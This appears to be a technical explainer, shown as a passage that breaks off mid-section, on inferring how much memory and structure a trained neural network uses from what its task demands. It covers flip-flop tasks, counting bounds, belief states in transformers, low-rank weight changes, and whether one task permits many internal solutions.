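# Inferring a neural network's internal capacity from the demands of its tasks

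## Task demand, available capacity and used capacity

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those units, usually through small corrections over many examples. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it, but the numbers have no labels, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do. One shortcut is to reason from the task, which seems to let researchers infer what a network holds in memory without inspecting it. If no system can perform a task without holding ten items in memory, and a network performs the task, then the network holds ten items somewhere.

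People often reason this way about each other. If a waiter takes five orders without a notepad and brings everyone the right dish, we can safely infer that he remembered all five on the way to the kitchen. But his success doesn't show whether he could have remembered twenty, whether he remembered them as a list or as a picture of faces round a table, or whether he also remembered the colour of the guests' coats.

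Interpretability researchers use this inference in two ways. The first is to decide what to look for. In a network that tracks an animal's position, for example, coordinates are a sensible first guess. The second is to argue that a model "must" contain some structure. Suppose a language model reads a list of chess moves and then correctly answers questions about the position. No system could do that reliably without some record of where the pieces are, so, the argument goes, the model must contain a representation of the board. This conclusion holds if "representation" means any arrangement of numbers from which the position can be derived, but not if it means a tidy map with 64 squares. Training doesn't guarantee such a map, because supervised training specifies the function a network should perform but not how the network performs it, as Sussillo and Barak (2012) pointed out in *Opening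 the Black Box*.

### Recurrent networks, transformers and rank

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, one per unit, from each step to the next. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the plainest version, mostly with 128 units:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

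Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the list of unit values after that step. $W_h$ and $W_x$ are matrices (tables of connection strengths), $b$ is a list of constant offsets, and the function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Another matrix, the readout, turns $h_t$ into the output. The matrices and offsets are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, while $h_t$ changes with every input.

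The state of a network is the set of internal values through which past inputs can affect future outputs. In a recurrent network, the state is $h_t$. Its size doesn't grow with the number of steps, so everything the network retains about earlier inputs has to fit into the same 128 numbers.

Transformers, the architecture of most large language models, store the past in a cache that grows with the text. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and adds both to the cache. A mechanism called attention compares the current token with every stored key and takes a weighted sum of the stored values. At step $t$, according to *Transformer-FSQ* (2026), the network therefore reads $t-1$ stored pairs in every layer. Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026), in *Key-Value Means*, describe the choice between transformers and recurrent networks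 as difficult because the transformer's growing memory slows each successive token, whereas linear recurrent networks typically use a fixed amount of computation per token but have limited recall. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, showed that a text-generating transformer amounts to a recurrent network with an unlimited state, so the same terms can describe both.

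The number of units is a crude measure of memory, because ten units can all carry the same signal. Rank avoids counting such copies. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its rank is the number of independent directions in the output. If the second row of a two-row matrix is twice the first, the second output is always double the first, so the rank is one. Singular values give a graded measure, since each is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks one direction. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. In trained networks many singular values are tiny but not exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which to ignore them.

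### The N-bit flip-flop

A flip-flop, in electronics, is a circuit that stores one bit. The task of the same name has N channels. At every step each channel receives −1, 0 or +1, and the network must report, for each channel, the last value that was not zero. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, write the correct output $y$ for channel $j$ at step $t$, given the input $u$, as

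$$y_{t,j} = \begin{cases} u_{t,j} & \text{if } u_{t,j} \neq 0 \\ y_{t-1,j} & \text{if } u_{t,j} = 0 \end{cases}$$

In the three-channel version, for example, the outputs might be +1, −1, −1. If the first channel then receives a −1 and the others receive zeros, the outputs should become −1, −1, −1. They should stay there through the next fifty steps of zeros. A +1 on the third channel should then change only the third output, giving −1, −1, +1.

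Sussillo and Barak trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units on this 3-bit version, and the task has since become a standard test case. It is a good running example because little about it is disputed. The network has to keep eight possible output combinations distinct through any number of zero inputs, so it needs three bits of memory.

### Demand, available and used

*Task demand* is the least memory, or the fewest independent variables, that any system needs to perform a task at a stated accuracy. The 3-bit flip-flop has a task demand of three bits. A circuit with three switches or a clerk with three coins could meet it, so task demand is a property of the task and not of any particular network. The accuracy has to be stated because the demand depends on it. A system that may get the third channel wrong half the time can guess that channel and needs only two bits.

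The literature also uses similar words for other quantities. Huang and colleagues use "memory demand" to mean the number of time steps one has to look back to predict the next output when the current correct output is also given. The flip-flop task has a memory demand of 1 by this definition, regardless of how many channels it has.

*Available capacity* is what the architecture provides before training: the size of the state, the number of units, and the number of parameters. The 128-unit network has a state of 128 numbers, which is far more than three bits however capacity is counted.

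*Used capacity* is the part of the available capacity on which the trained network's outputs depend. A unit adds nothing to used capacity if its value can be anything without changing any present or later output. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction, between memory capacity and memory utilization, in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*. They warn that capacity alone can mislead, since models with similar capacities may learn to use them to different degrees.

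If a network performs its task, its used capacity lies between the task's demand and the network's available capacity, all measured in the same units. Those two limits are usually far apart. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors (2018)* contains a hand-built design that uses two dimensions for each bit, so six state variables are enough for the 3-bit task. Tamura and Tanaka trained networks with 20 state variables, of which as few as six passed through a nonlinear function. Networks with 128 or 1,000 units therefore have far more state variables than the task needs.

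The excess has a practical purpose, though. When Tamura and Tanaka trained networks with six nonlinear units directly, only about 29 percent of the runs reached the compact solution they wanted. Starting with ten nonlinear units, then cutting the trained network down and retraining it, raised the rate to about 78 percent. A small network may be able to hold a solution that training seldom finds. Builders therefore have good reason to provide more capacity than the task demands, which makes the size of the finished network weak evidence of how much capacity it uses.

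Large language models show a similar gap from the other side. Oren and colleagues limited the cache of several such models by discarding stored tokens, with no further training, and tested them on four long-range tasks. The results were nearly as good as with the full cache, in some cases with only one eighth of it. In those cases most of the available state made little difference to the outputs. (On another task it might, and "nearly" leaves room for some loss.)

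### Working memory, dimensions and stored knowledge

"Capacity" can mean three different things in a network, and an argument about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Working memory is the information that the state carries from past inputs to future outputs. In a language model, this includes the name of a character introduced a page ago. The fact that Paris is the capital of France comes from the parameters instead, unless the text has mentioned it. Parnichkun and colleagues measure only working memory in this sense.

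Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much small recurrent networks can hold in working memory. They gave each network a random list of 64 numbers to reproduce some steps later. Networks with fewer than 64 units per layer made errors, while larger ones reproduced the list almost perfectly, whichever recurrent architecture they used. This suggests a capacity of about one real number per unit. At that rate, the 128-unit network can hold about 128 real numbers, while the flip-flop task requires it to retain three signs.

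Networks trained to memorise random pairings of inputs and labels could recall roughly five bits per parameter. Estimates for transformers are a little lower. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter for the GPT family. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from synthetic facts. These figures are upper limits, measured by deliberately filling networks to capacity. The 128-unit flip-flop network has about 17,000 parameters, so at five bits each it could store about 85,000 bits about its task, although the rule it has to learn fits on one line.

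Having a lot of one kind of capacity does not make up for a shortage of the other. When Collins and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, architectures with equal numbers of parameters did about equally well even when their numbers of units differed. The capacity to store knowledge limited performance, and extra working memory gave no visible benefit. Those networks were small and date from 2016, but it is still the case that good performance on a task may be evidence of the capacity of a network's parameters and reveal very little about the capacity of its state.

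The remaining sense of capacity is the number of dimensions in a representation. The values of all the units at one moment define a point in a space with one axis per unit, and this point moves as the network runs. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, which covers brains as well as models, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish three ways to count the dimensions the point moves through. The ambient dimension is the number of units. The embedding dimension is the number of straight-line directions needed to capture a given share of the activity, commonly 80 percent of its variance. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate the point on the curve or surface it moves along. In their example, a ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one angle locates any point on it.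 A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, and a warped ring may have three or more. Activity recorded from head-direction cells in mice forms a ring so twisted that it spreads over many dimensions, though a single angle still locates any point on it.

Bits and dimensions need to be counted separately. The 3-bit flip-flop task has eight memory states, which hold three bits of information however they are arranged. A network can place them at the corners of a cube, which takes three dimensions, or spread them over as many as seven, and its outputs would be just as correct.

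### The used capacity of the 128-unit network

Some evidence suggests that a 128-unit network uses about three dimensions of its capacity once it has learned the 3-bit flip-flop. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks (2019)* reports that, across all the architectures in the study, the network's state roughly traced out the corners of a three-dimensional cube. A representative network had eight stable fixed points (states it returns to after a small disturbance), one for each combination of outputs.

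But Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit network contained more than the eight states the task required. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were the memories, and most of the others were saddles, unstable points that steer the state from one memory to another. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, and two further fixed points had "no obvious utility". The input pulses also pushed the state along directions outside the cube's three dimensions. These extra points and directions count as used capacity if the outputs depend on them, but a picture of the cube doesn't show whether they do.

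Researchers lean towards three views on what can be inferred about a network from its task. The first is that the task determines the structure, so any network that performs the 3-bit flip-flop ends up with much the same three-bit organisation. On this view, harder tasks leave even less room for alternatives, an idea Cao and Yamins named the Contravariance Principle. The second is that networks can perform the same task equally well with widely different internal structures, a variation Huang and colleagues call solution degeneracy. The third, which Parnichkun and colleagues represent, is that the capacity a network uses cannot be worked out from its task or its size and has to be measured in the trained network.

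## The view that task demands determine internal structure

People who hold this view expect to predict roughly what a trained network contains from a precise description of its task, without examining the network's internals. They assume that every task requires some minimum internal capacity, and that training brings a network close to that minimum and leaves it there. The existence of a minimum can be established by proof, but whether training ends near it has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends a good deal on how training begins.

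### Counting the histories a network must keep apart

If two different input sequences leave a network in the same state, it will respond identically to anything that follows, because past inputs can affect later outputs only through the state. If the task then requires different outputs for the same later inputs, the network will get at least one of them wrong. A network that makes no mistakes must therefore be in different states after any two sequences for which the same later inputs can require different outputs.

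This gives a way to count. Put two histories in the same class if they call for the same outputs under every possible continuation. If a task has $k$ such classes, the network needs at least $k$ distinct states, and telling $k$ states apart takes at least

$$\log_2 k \ \text{bits}$$

of memory. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata (idealised machines with a fixed number of states), makes the same argument precise. According to the theorem, the smallest machine for a job has exactly $k$ states, and any two machines of that size are identical apart from the names of their states.

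In the 3-bit flip-flop task, one input history might leave the correct output at +1, −1, −1 and another at +1, −1, +1. A single further step of zeros separates them, since the third output should be −1 in one case and +1 in the other. The same is true of any two histories that end in different output combinations, of which there are eight. Histories that end in the same combination never need separating, regardless of when the pulses came or in what order. So there are eight classes (ignoring the opening steps, before every channel has had its first pulse), which require at least $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. With $N$ channels there are $2^N$ classes and the minimum is $N$ bits.

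A tolerance for error lowers the minimum smoothly. If the stored signs are equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the network may get each channel wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, information theory puts the minimum at

$$N\,[1 - H(\varepsilon)], \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

For three channels and a 5 percent error rate this comes to about 2.1 bits instead of three.

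Three bits don't translate into a number of units until one decides how precisely a unit can hold its value. If nothing disturbs a tanh unit, it can hold eight evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, or eight million, so one unit is enough for the flip-flop's memory. Now suppose that noise can shift each value by up to 0.1. Eight values still fit, about 0.29 apart. If the noise can reach 0.4, only three values stay distinguishable (−1, 0 and +1), which is too few for one unit, but two units have nine combinations between them. At 0.6 only two values survive, and the network needs three units. In general, if each unit has $m$ distinguishable values, $n$ units have $m^n$ combinations, so

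$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 k}{\log_2 m}.$$

Computers usually store a unit's value in 16 or 32 bits, so without noise the bound would allow a single unit to hold a dozen channels, which would be surprising in a trained network.

The readout supplies a more useful limit. In the standard recurrent network each output is a weighted sum of the unit values plus a constant, and weighted sums can't create new directions. The eight correct outputs of the flip-flop task are the corners of a cube, which span three dimensions, so the states behind them must span at least three dimensions too, however little noise there is. One unit with eight levels has enough bits but fails this test, because no weighted sum can turn a single number into three independent signs. Strictly speaking, this is a requirement of the task and the readout together, not of the task alone. (Effective state-size, the measure that Parnichkun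 and colleagues propose, rests on a related theorem about rank.)

### Belief states as the minimum for prediction

The flip-flop task always has one correct output. In next-token prediction, several continuations are usually possible, so the best a network can do is output the right probability for each. By the same counting argument, two pasts need different states if they imply different probabilities for any part of the future, even a distant part. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, took this result from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, and used it to predict how activations are arranged inside small transformers.

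Their data came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. Someone who knows how the source works but sees only its tokens can do no better than keep track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

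$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, starting in one hidden state, emits $x$ and moves to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One example is a source that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle, and all three are equally likely before any token arrives. After seeing a 1, an observer should assign a probability of two-thirds to the random bit coming next and one-third to the 0, because the fixed position always produces a 1 and the random one does so only half the time. After a second 1, the observer is certain that a 0 follows.

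The histories 01 and 10 both leave the next token at fifty-fifty. After 01, the next token is the random bit, and a 0 always follows it. After 10, the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next, but if a 0 appears, a 1 always follows. A network that merged the two histories would predict the next token just as well but the one after it less accurately. Working through every possible sequence gives seven belief states, although the source has only three hidden states. Predicting this source takes more memory than generating its output, at least until the observer has found the position in the cycle.

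The main experiment of Shai and colleagues used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Mess3 clearly shows the difference between bits and dimensions. Exact prediction over sequences of unlimited length would require infinitely many states, and so unlimited bits, but two numbers are enough to locate any belief. The sequences in the experiment had at most ten tokens, which allows 88,572 histories, and 17 bits are enough to label them.

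Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3, purely to predict the next token. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In this transformer, the list had 64 numbers. For each input sequence, they recorded the 64 numbers after the last layer and calculated the correct belief. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the correct beliefs across all sequences. When they plotted these sums for every sequence, the fractal appeared.

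A regression from 64 numbers can fit a pattern by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training, which rules out the architecture or the starting weights as its source. The fit remained good when they ran the regression on only 20 percent of the data and tested it on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. Networks with lower prediction error also had a more accurate fractal.

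Even so, Mess3 is an easier test of the theory, because distances between its beliefs closely match distances between next-token probabilities. A network that outputs the right probabilities therefore has to hold much the same information in its last layer. A harder test uses a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they joined the residual streams of all the layers, not in the last layer or any other single layer. Distances in the joined streams matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network was distinguishing histories that mattered only for later tokens.

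This follows from the counting argument for a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible, but not for a transformer, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A transformer's cache keeps an entry for every earlier token, so all the histories stay distinct whether or not the network computes a belief. The task also doesn't require beliefs to be recoverable by a weighted sum. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without any such linear arrangement. Training therefore adds this arrangement beyond what the task requires, so its presence is evidence more about training than about task demands.

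The experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions. Shai and colleagues suggest that any model with the lowest possible error needs at least as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest model of the source has states. For a realistic board game, that number would exceed the width of the residual stream. A transformer could then hold the beliefs only in some compressed form, which the theory doesn't yet specify.

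### Neuronal task complexity

A result in neuroscience resembles the counting bound but limits a different quantity. In many experiments, the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons varies along far fewer directions than there are neurons. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) explain this with a quantity they call neuronal task complexity.

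Take a monkey that reaches towards targets in different directions. Two parameters describe its behaviour at any moment: the angle of the reach and the time since the reach began. Neural activity changes smoothly with both, so two reaches at nearly the same angle produce nearly the same activity. One can therefore measure how far a parameter has to change before the activity stops resembling what it was. Neuronal task complexity is the number of such distances that fit into the whole range of the task. If there are $K$ parameters, with ranges $L_1, \dots, L_K$ and similarity distances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, it is, up to a constant factor,

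$$\text{NTC} \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{L_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity no longer resembles itself after the reach direction changes by 90 degrees or 200 milliseconds pass. A full circle contains four such angles and a 600-millisecond reach contains three such periods, so the complexity is about 12 if the constant is one. Gao and Ganguli derive the complexity as an upper limit on the embedding dimension of the averaged activity (its number of straight-line directions). In the example, the dimension would be at most about 12 whether the experimenter recorded a hundred neurons or a million. Gao and Ganguli also found that the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of the activity grows only with the logarithm of the complexity. Their recordings from monkeys' motor areas during an eight-direction reaching task fitted both results.

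The task sets an upper limit on the dimensions that an experiment can reveal, whereas counting gives a lower limit on the memory that a system must have. A simple task can't produce many dimensions of activity in any network whose activity is smooth. Someone who confuses the two limits may therefore mistake a finding of few dimensions for evidence that training has reduced the network to what the task needs. Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) make this complaint about neuroscience in *How the Brain Might Work*. In their reading, measured activity seems to reach the limit set by the task, so the few dimensions that researchers see in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple experiments.

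The flip-flop network has the same kind of upper limit. The average activity for its eight memories can span at most seven dimensions, and a linear readout requires at least three. Measuring three would therefore be informative, because the experiment allowed for more, but finding only that there are at most seven would add nothing to that limit.

Neuronal task complexity also depends partly on the neurons, because the similarity distances $\lambda$ come from their activity, while the ranges $L$ come from the task. If a second circuit performed the same reaches with activity that changed twice as fast in both parameters, its complexity would be four times as high.

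### Low-rank changes from training

The second premise needs evidence that training stops near the minimum when nothing in the task forces it to. Some of the best evidence comes from Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*. They trained recurrent networks of 256 units on three neuroscience tasks: a two-channel flip-flop, a decision about whichever of two noisy signals a cue picks out, and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection strength (or weight) slightly to reduce the error. It could change all 65,536 recurrent weights.

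They then split the trained matrix into the part that was there at the start and the part that training had added:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W.$$

To test how much of $\Delta W$ mattered, they kept only its largest singular values, adding one at a time and rerunning the network after each addition. When training had started from recurrent weights of zero, the error vanished at rank two for the flip-flop, four for the cued decision and six for the pulse comparison. This is stronger evidence than a plot of singular values because it tests whether the outputs depend on the discarded ones.

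The rank of $W$ limits how many dimensions the network's activity can occupy. If $W$ has rank two, the units can influence one another along only two directions. Two inputs can push the state along two more, so the activity of the two-channel flip-flop network stays within a four-dimensional subspace of its 256-dimensional state space.

Schuessler and colleagues traced the low rank to the form of the updates, in a simpler linear network that has to bring one output to a target value $\hat z$. Let $m$ be the list of weights through which the input enters and $w$ the list through which the output leaves. Starting from zero recurrent weights, the first change that gradient descent makes is proportional to

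$$\hat z\, w\, m^{T}.$$

The first update to the recurrent weights is a table in which each entry is one number from the list $w$ times one number from the list $m$. All its rows are multiples of the same row, so its rank is one. Later updates only combine the same two lists in other ways, so the total change never exceeds rank two, even in a network of 1,024 units. The error reaches the recurrent weights only through the inputs and outputs, so if there are few of those, training can change the weights in only a few directions.

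Most networks, however, don't start from zero. With random starting weights $W_0$, Schuessler and colleagues found that a weight change $\Delta W$ of rank between two and ten was enough to remove 95 percent of the initial error. Only the change had low rank. The complete matrix $W$ was dominated by its random part, which has full rank, and the network needed that part. When they shuffled the entries of $W_0$ and left $\Delta W$ alone, performance collapsed in all three tasks unless the starting weights had been very weak. Training had made a small, simple adjustment to a large random network, and the result depended on the details of both, so the trained network contained much more than its task needed.

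### One task, two starting points

In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) derived how a linear recurrent network learns to keep a running total of a noisy input while gradually forgetting old input. Input from $t$ time units ago should have weight $e^{-c_\star t}$, where $c_\star$ is the rate of forgetting. The current total is a single number that captures everything past input contributes to future outputs, so the minimum internal state is one-dimensional.

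How long a linear network remembers depends on the eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a signal along one of its special directions. Activity along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ fades at the rate $1 - \lambda$, so it fades quickly when $\lambda$ is zero and slowly when $\lambda$ is just below 1. To forget at a rate of 0.2, the network needs an eigenvalue of 0.8.

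If the starting weights are small, all the eigenvalues begin in a tight cluster around zero. Early in training the input weights and output weights grow and turn towards each other, and the recurrent matrix gains strength along the direction they come to share. One eigenvalue then leaves the cluster and travels to 0.8. A network of 250 units has 63,000 adjustable weights, but after this opening phase Bordelon and colleagues could describe its progress with two variables: its current rate of forgetting, $c$, and the strength of its input and output weights, $u$. The network then counts an input of age $t$ with weight $u^2 e^{-ct}$, and the error is the squared difference from the correct weight, added up over all ages:

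$$L(u, c) = \int_0^\infty \left(u^2 e^{-ct} - e^{-c_\star t}\right)^2 dt,$$

which is zero when $u = 1$ and $c = c_\star$. The predictions agreed closely with simulations of the whole network.

When Bordelon and colleagues added an oscillation to the target, the target depended on the past through two numbers instead of one (roughly, the oscillation's size and phase), and two eigenvalues left the cluster. In both cases, training builds the minimum number of directions the task requires. For the integrator, the theory also explains how the eigenvalue leaves the cluster. For the oscillator, they placed two eigenvalues outside the cluster by hand and used the theory to predict their paths from there. With three different rates of forgetting, the eigenvalues that left the cluster collided and separated several times before settling, which the theory doesn't yet cover.

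The result reverses when the starting weights are large. The initial cluster of eigenvalues is then a wide disc, and the eigenvalue that the task calls for may already lie inside it. In one simulation the target was 0.7 and the disc had a radius of 0.98. The network learned the task with no visible movement of any eigenvalue, by mixing the many rates of forgetting that it already had. Researchers call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the rich regime, or feature learning, in which training reshapes the internal representation. For very large networks, Bordelon and colleagues proved that lazy learning can reach the target if and only if

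$$1 - \sigma < c_\star < 1 + \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the starting weights.

So the same task, which requires only one dimension, can produce a network with one dominant direction or one with memory spread over many directions. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional dynamics come from the task in combination with gradient descent and the starting weights, not from the task's structure alone.

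### Small weights and low rank

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, offer an explanation of why training should favour low rank at all. Gradient descent is known for its tendency to find solutions with small weights. In their task, a linear network receives one number and has to reproduce it after a delay. They showed that the solution with the smallest weights has a recurrent matrix of rank one, and that gradient descent from a small start finds a solution much like it. Every additional direction costs weight and doesn't improve the output. (When they penalised activity instead of weights, the best solutions had high rank.)

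Qian and Pehlevan also describe the rank of trained recurrent networks as roughly proportional to the dimension of the task. They cite the two studies above and *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (Clark, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), which itself describes ordinary training as reaching a single point in a vast space of possible solutions. The proportionality is loose. The integrator, the oscillator and the two-channel flip-flop fit it, but the comparison of two pulses needed the highest rank of the three tasks that Schuessler and colleagues tried, even though it only requires remembering the size of one pulse and making a yes-or-no decision. Rank six is low for a network of 256 units, but no one would have worked out that number from the task.

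### Several tasks in one network

The most direct support for the view comes from an experiment that changed what a network had to keep separate without changing the component tasks. In *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), Turner and Barak trained recurrent networks on several small memory tasks at once. Each task had its own input and output, so the network could use separate states for each task or share states between them. In the simplest version, each task was to remember one of two values.

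They compared three training conditions. In the gated condition, each trial involved only one task, and training ignored the outputs for the other tasks. The orthogonal condition was the same except that those other outputs had to be zero. In the parallel condition, the network performed all the tasks at once. The counting argument gives a different minimum for each condition, shown here for six tasks.

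| Condition | Histories to keep apart | Bits | Dimensions the outputs span | Unstable directions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 2 | 1 | 1 | One, however many tasks |
| Orthogonal | 12 | 3.6 | 6 | Rise in proportion to the number of tasks |
| Parallel | 64 | 6 | 6 | Rise in proportion to the number of tasks |

The gated condition needs only one bit because the same stored value can drive all six outputs, five of which don't count. The last column gives Turner and Barak's results for two to six tasks. Along an unstable direction, the recurrent connections push the state away from its resting point, and in these networks such directions accompany the formation of new memory states. The networks developed more unstable directions only when the outputs had to differ. Turner and Barak call this tendency the simplicity bias, meaning that networks develop the simplest dynamics sufficient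 for all the tasks together.

The pattern in the table follows the number of dimensions, not the number of bits. In the orthogonal condition, doubling the number of tasks requires only one more bit, but the number of unstable directions grew in proportion to the number of tasks, as did the number of dimensions a linear readout requires. If a task's minimum does predict structure in networks like these, that minimum depends partly on the readout.

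Turner and Barak also watched the memory states appear during training. At first the network returned to a single resting state after any input. Then that state became unstable and a pair of stable states formed, one on each side. From that point, the inputs of every task drove the network towards the same pair. If the pair could serve all the tasks, the error fell, so training didn't create another. In the parallel condition it couldn't, and a second pair formed later.

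This account implies that the simplicity bias depends on a network's training history. To test this, the researchers took networks that had learned separate states in the orthogonal condition and retrained them in the gated condition, where one shared pair of states would have been enough. The networks kept their separate states, even with added noise. Training that starts from almost nothing therefore builds only the structure the task requires, but it doesn't remove extra structure that a network already has.

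Ordinary training can strongly favour one kind of solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks to keep a running total of whichever of two signals a cue selected. They used four scales of starting weights, with ten random starts at each. All 40 networks learned the same kind of solution, with one line of resting states for each cue, and the activity of any one network predicted that of the others almost perfectly. The scale of the starting weights made little difference on this task, although it was decisive for the linear integrator. Training produced a different kind of solution only when Qian and Pehlevan penalised similarity to the usual one.

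### From a minimum size to a structure

If a trained network has exactly the minimum capacity its task requires, the task determines its structure. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two machines of the smallest size that can do the same task differ only in the names of their states. Similarly, in control theory, any two linear systems of the smallest possible dimension that turn the same inputs into the same outputs differ only in their choice of coordinates. A researcher who understood one such network would understand them all, and could work out what to look for before training any of them. According to the Contravariance Principle, harder tasks should also leave fewer alternative structures.

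This guarantee does not extend to a network with slightly more states than the minimum. If a flip-flop machine has nine states instead of eight, the extra state can duplicate any of the eight memories, and there are many possible ways of moving between the two copies. Each of these machines performs the task perfectly. The argument therefore has to depend more on the experiments than on the theorems, and the experiments support it best for small recurrent networks with few inputs and outputs, simple tasks and small initial weights.

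The counting bound holds even without the premise about training, and it is most useful for ruling things out. Two units with two distinguishable values each can't perform the 3-bit flip-flop, whatever the training method. If a network reports the third channel correctly after fifty steps of zeros, the sign of that channel is in its state, and a researcher who looks for it there and finds nothing has used the wrong method. But the bound doesn't determine which units hold the sign, how they encode it, or what else the state contains. The network might keep a record of when each pulse arrived, even though no correct output depends on it, and the number of classes would still be eight.

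## The view that one task permits many internal structures

A flip-flop machine with eight states can work in only one way, but one with nine can work in many. People who hold this view think trained networks are almost always like the larger machine, because they have far more capacity than the task demands. The task alone therefore can't determine how a network uses its capacity, which also depends on the starting weights, the training settings and any penalty on weights or activity. As a result, networks trained on the same task can differ in internal structure and in untested behaviour, which is called solution degeneracy.

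The claim that one task permits many internal structures matters when two networks store the same information by different means, or when one uses much more capacity than the other. It would be trivial if it only meant that no two networks have the same weights, because renumbering a network's units rearranges its weight matrix without changing what it computes.

### Networks that differ after the same training

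The flip-flop task gives this view only modest support. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics* (Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) found the cube of memory states in every architecture, but also found differences in geometry. As Huang and colleagues summarise the result, trained networks can share features such as the arrangement of their fixed points while the distances between their states vary widely.

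Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found larger differences in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Networks that had learned the same task had qualitatively different dynamics and behaved differently on inputs unlike those in training. The counting argument can't rule this out because it covers only the task's inputs.

More recently, in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms, ranging from 4–7 to 30–50 cycles per second. A short pulse signaled which rhythm to produce, and the output was the average activity of all the units. Training scored only how much of the output's power lay in the right frequency band, so the networks could use any internal mechanism to produce the rhythms.

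The networks used three mechanisms. Sometimes a different group of units became active. Sometimes the same units stayed active, but their average level shifted, which changed the speed of the oscillation. In other cases the units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average. The mechanism used for a particular pair of rhythms varied from one training run to the next, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm had a largely separate population of units.

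Networks can also solve memory tasks in different ways. A network can hold an item in persistent activity, with the same units active throughout the delay, or in sequential activity, with different groups of units active one after another. Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained networks on several memory tasks while varying properties of both the circuit and the task. The networks' activity fell along a continuous range from persistent to sequential, depending on these properties. Because some of the properties belonged to the task, the study supports the idea that task details influence structure. It is also evidence that a description like "remember one item for a few seconds" is not detailed enough to predict that structure.

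### Lazy and rich learning

The scale of the starting weights is probably the best understood influence outside the task. It determined whether the linear integrator built one new direction of memory or mixed many that it already had. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) explains the difference with a smaller problem, "exclusive or". A network receives two inputs, each on or off, and has to give one answer if exactly one input is on and another answer otherwise. No weighted sum of the inputs can separate the two cases, so the network needs a hidden layer of units between input and output.

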